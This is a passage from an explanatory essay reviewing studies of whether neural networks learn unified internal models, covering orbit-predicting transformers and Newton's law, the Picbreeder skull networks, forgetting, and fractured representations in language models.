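They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A program that searched for a formula matching these predictions found a different one in each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the most similar known cases, the program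 recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions every time.

Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came at random from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. The differences between the samples' formulas are better evidence that no short formula fits those predictions than that the network has five laws.

The comparison with the simple method was also unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but if the planet is much lighter than its sun, its mass hardly affects its orbit. The network would therefore have had to infer the mass from two sample forces in each test system, while the simple method was given the mass. Two of the other results avoid this problem. For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the effect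 of mass. The network also failed in a version with two bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, each starting with an unrelated random vector, so the network had to learn that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. When they used a linear probe to read positions from the token vectors, a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The network predicted positions so well that it must have had some accurate way of handling them, but perhaps not one it could easily use for a new task.

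Liu and colleagues trained new transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the training inputs so that the networks learned to handle their own small errors. They varied how many past positions each network received. The table shows how well linear probes could recover two kinds of information from the networks' activations, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
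|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that a network with a long memory fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, while one with a short memory computes forces, as Newton did. The result for two positions is less surprising than it sounds, because a planet's next position is roughly twice its current position minus its previous one, plus a small term proportional to the force. A network that sees only two positions has to compute something like that term to predict accurately. Every simulated sun also had the same mass, so the force depended only on where the planet was. The evidence comes from probes, so it shows that the networks contain information about ellipses or forces, but not that they use it to make predictions.

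Both kinds of network learned a real regularity, because the planets' orbits are ellipses. The networks with the longer memory also made better predictions. If a researcher only wants to know where a planet will be, Kepler's concept is the right one. Newton's is needed for questions that go beyond the orbit, such as how strongly the sun pulls on the planet.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

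Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that give the same output for every possible input. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. Each neuron's activity across the pixels also makes a picture, which lets researchers see how the network builds the final image.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures, and the site randomly changed the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network of equivalent design with random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual training method, and the two skulls look identical.

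In the evolved network, the activity is left-right symmetrical from the early layers on, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the activity is a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if separate parts of the network do the same job in different cases, such as drawing the left and right sides of a symmetrical face. It is entangled if features that should be independent affect each other, so that changing the mouth also distorts the eyes. In the opposite, a unified factored representation, the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. If a network used one mechanism for "inside" in small frames and another in large ones, its representation would be fractured.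 If changing either mechanism also affected how the network recoloured objects, the representation would also be entangled.

The main evidence comes from varying one weight at a time. Changing one weight in the evolved skull opens and closes its mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In an evolved picture of an apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually smears the picture and breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, but they published the full set online.

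The trained network might have looked as orderly as the evolved one if the researchers had examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They tried one standard way of recombining the neurons, which revealed only slightly more order. They also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't favour single neurons, and the evolved network's skull still varied in more meaningful ways than the trained network's.

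But the two networks had very different histories. Picbreeder's visitors chose among pictures made by randomly changing networks' weights, so a network was more likely to have descendants if changes to its weights produced attractive variations. In effect, the visitors were selecting for the property that Kumar and colleagues later measured. Symmetry also appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. The trained network had only one picture to learn from, and a single picture of a skull doesn't show that its mouth can open.

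Kumar and colleagues agree that the order of learning matters, and they don't blame gradient descent alone. When an earlier study used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to evolve networks toward a fixed picture, the results had many more neurons and connections than the originals. A fixed target may therefore matter more than the training method. Either way, the two skulls are a real example of identical behaviour coming from very different internal processes, which is the possibility Block's lookup table was meant to show.

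### Forgetting and training for regularity

Two follow-up studies from 2026 tested whether these differences have practical consequences. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both, as well as on the skull study, so other groups still need to test the idea.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied how networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. In one task, networks computed y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. In a unified network, a single weight k can set the slope of both sides, so that y = k|x|. They fine-tuned networks on a different slope using only positive values of x, then trained them back to the original, many times over. Afterwards they checked the negative side, which the fine-tuning had not included.

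The unified networks forgot substantially less than ordinary ones, both on this task and on Picbreeder images. This advantage depends on training with changes that suit the network, because an asymmetrical pattern or a slope too far from the current one can break up the unified representation. Lehman and Stanley also note that a repeating triangular wave fits the same data as |x| between −1 and 1, so a network could have a unified representation of the wrong function.

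The test doesn't distinguish unified networks from divided ones. A network with completely separate parts for positive and negative x would be fractured, but fine-tuning one part wouldn't change the other, so the network would forget nothing. The results are therefore better evidence that entanglement causes forgetting than that fracture does.

Sheppard and colleagues tried to produce better representations with gradient descent. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild the main network's activity. The main network then had to do its task while keeping its activity easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular internal patterns than one trained normally.

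They also applied the method to division on the 97-hour clock. Combined with weight decay, the best version reached 99% on new questions in about one-twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone, comparing medians of eight runs each. Without weight decay, the method reduced the number of steps more than a hundredfold. These figures count only the main network's steps, not the training of the autoencoder.

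Faster grokking is good evidence that the method helps a network find a general solution, but a solution can be easy to compress without being unified and factored. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest description of a single picture, such as the skull, need not have separate parts for opening the mouth or winking.

### From small networks to language models

Nobody can draw a language model's entire behaviour as a picture, so Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of fracture in models' answers. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed to replace every other word in a sentence.

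These examples are only suggestive. Each had only three trials, and GPT-4o may have changed extra words to keep the sentence grammatical, not because it has separate mechanisms for finding positions in lists of numbers and words. GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's mistake with animals. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model may be fractured even when its answers are right, as with the skull. That is true, but it means good answers can never count against their hypothesis, so testing it requires looking inside the model.

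The evidence from inside the model is mixed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating the sum, while a separate path works out the last digit. Kumar and colleagues treat the estimate as a sign of fracture, but the two paths do different jobs, and finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, as on a ten-hour clock. The calculation would be fractured in their sense if the model used one last-digit path when counting pencils and another when counting chickens.

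A large model can also have a concept and not apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times. They labelled the forces only as "outcomes" in the prompt. Most of the models' predictions for the other times were poor. All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

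The small studies show what can happen in a neural network, but they don't measure how often it happens in a language model. A network trained only on orbits has little need for a concept of force. A language model's training data includes addition in recipes, invoices and physics problems, and Kumar and colleagues think this could lead the model to develop either one shared mechanism or many separate ones. The algorithm a small network learns can also depend on its starting weights or on how many past positions it receives as input, so a result from one design may not apply even to another small network.

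The method of extending small datasets is easier to transfer because it needs only a model's answers. An ARC puzzle already works this way, since its demonstrations are a small dataset and the solver's answer on the test grid shows how the solver extends it. Vafa and colleagues also repeat the test with many different labels. To check whether a language model groups objects by position or by colour, a researcher could label a few objects in each of many new tasks and compare the model's guesses about the others. But the researcher would have to think of position and colour first, because the test can only compare a model with a structure that someone has already specified.
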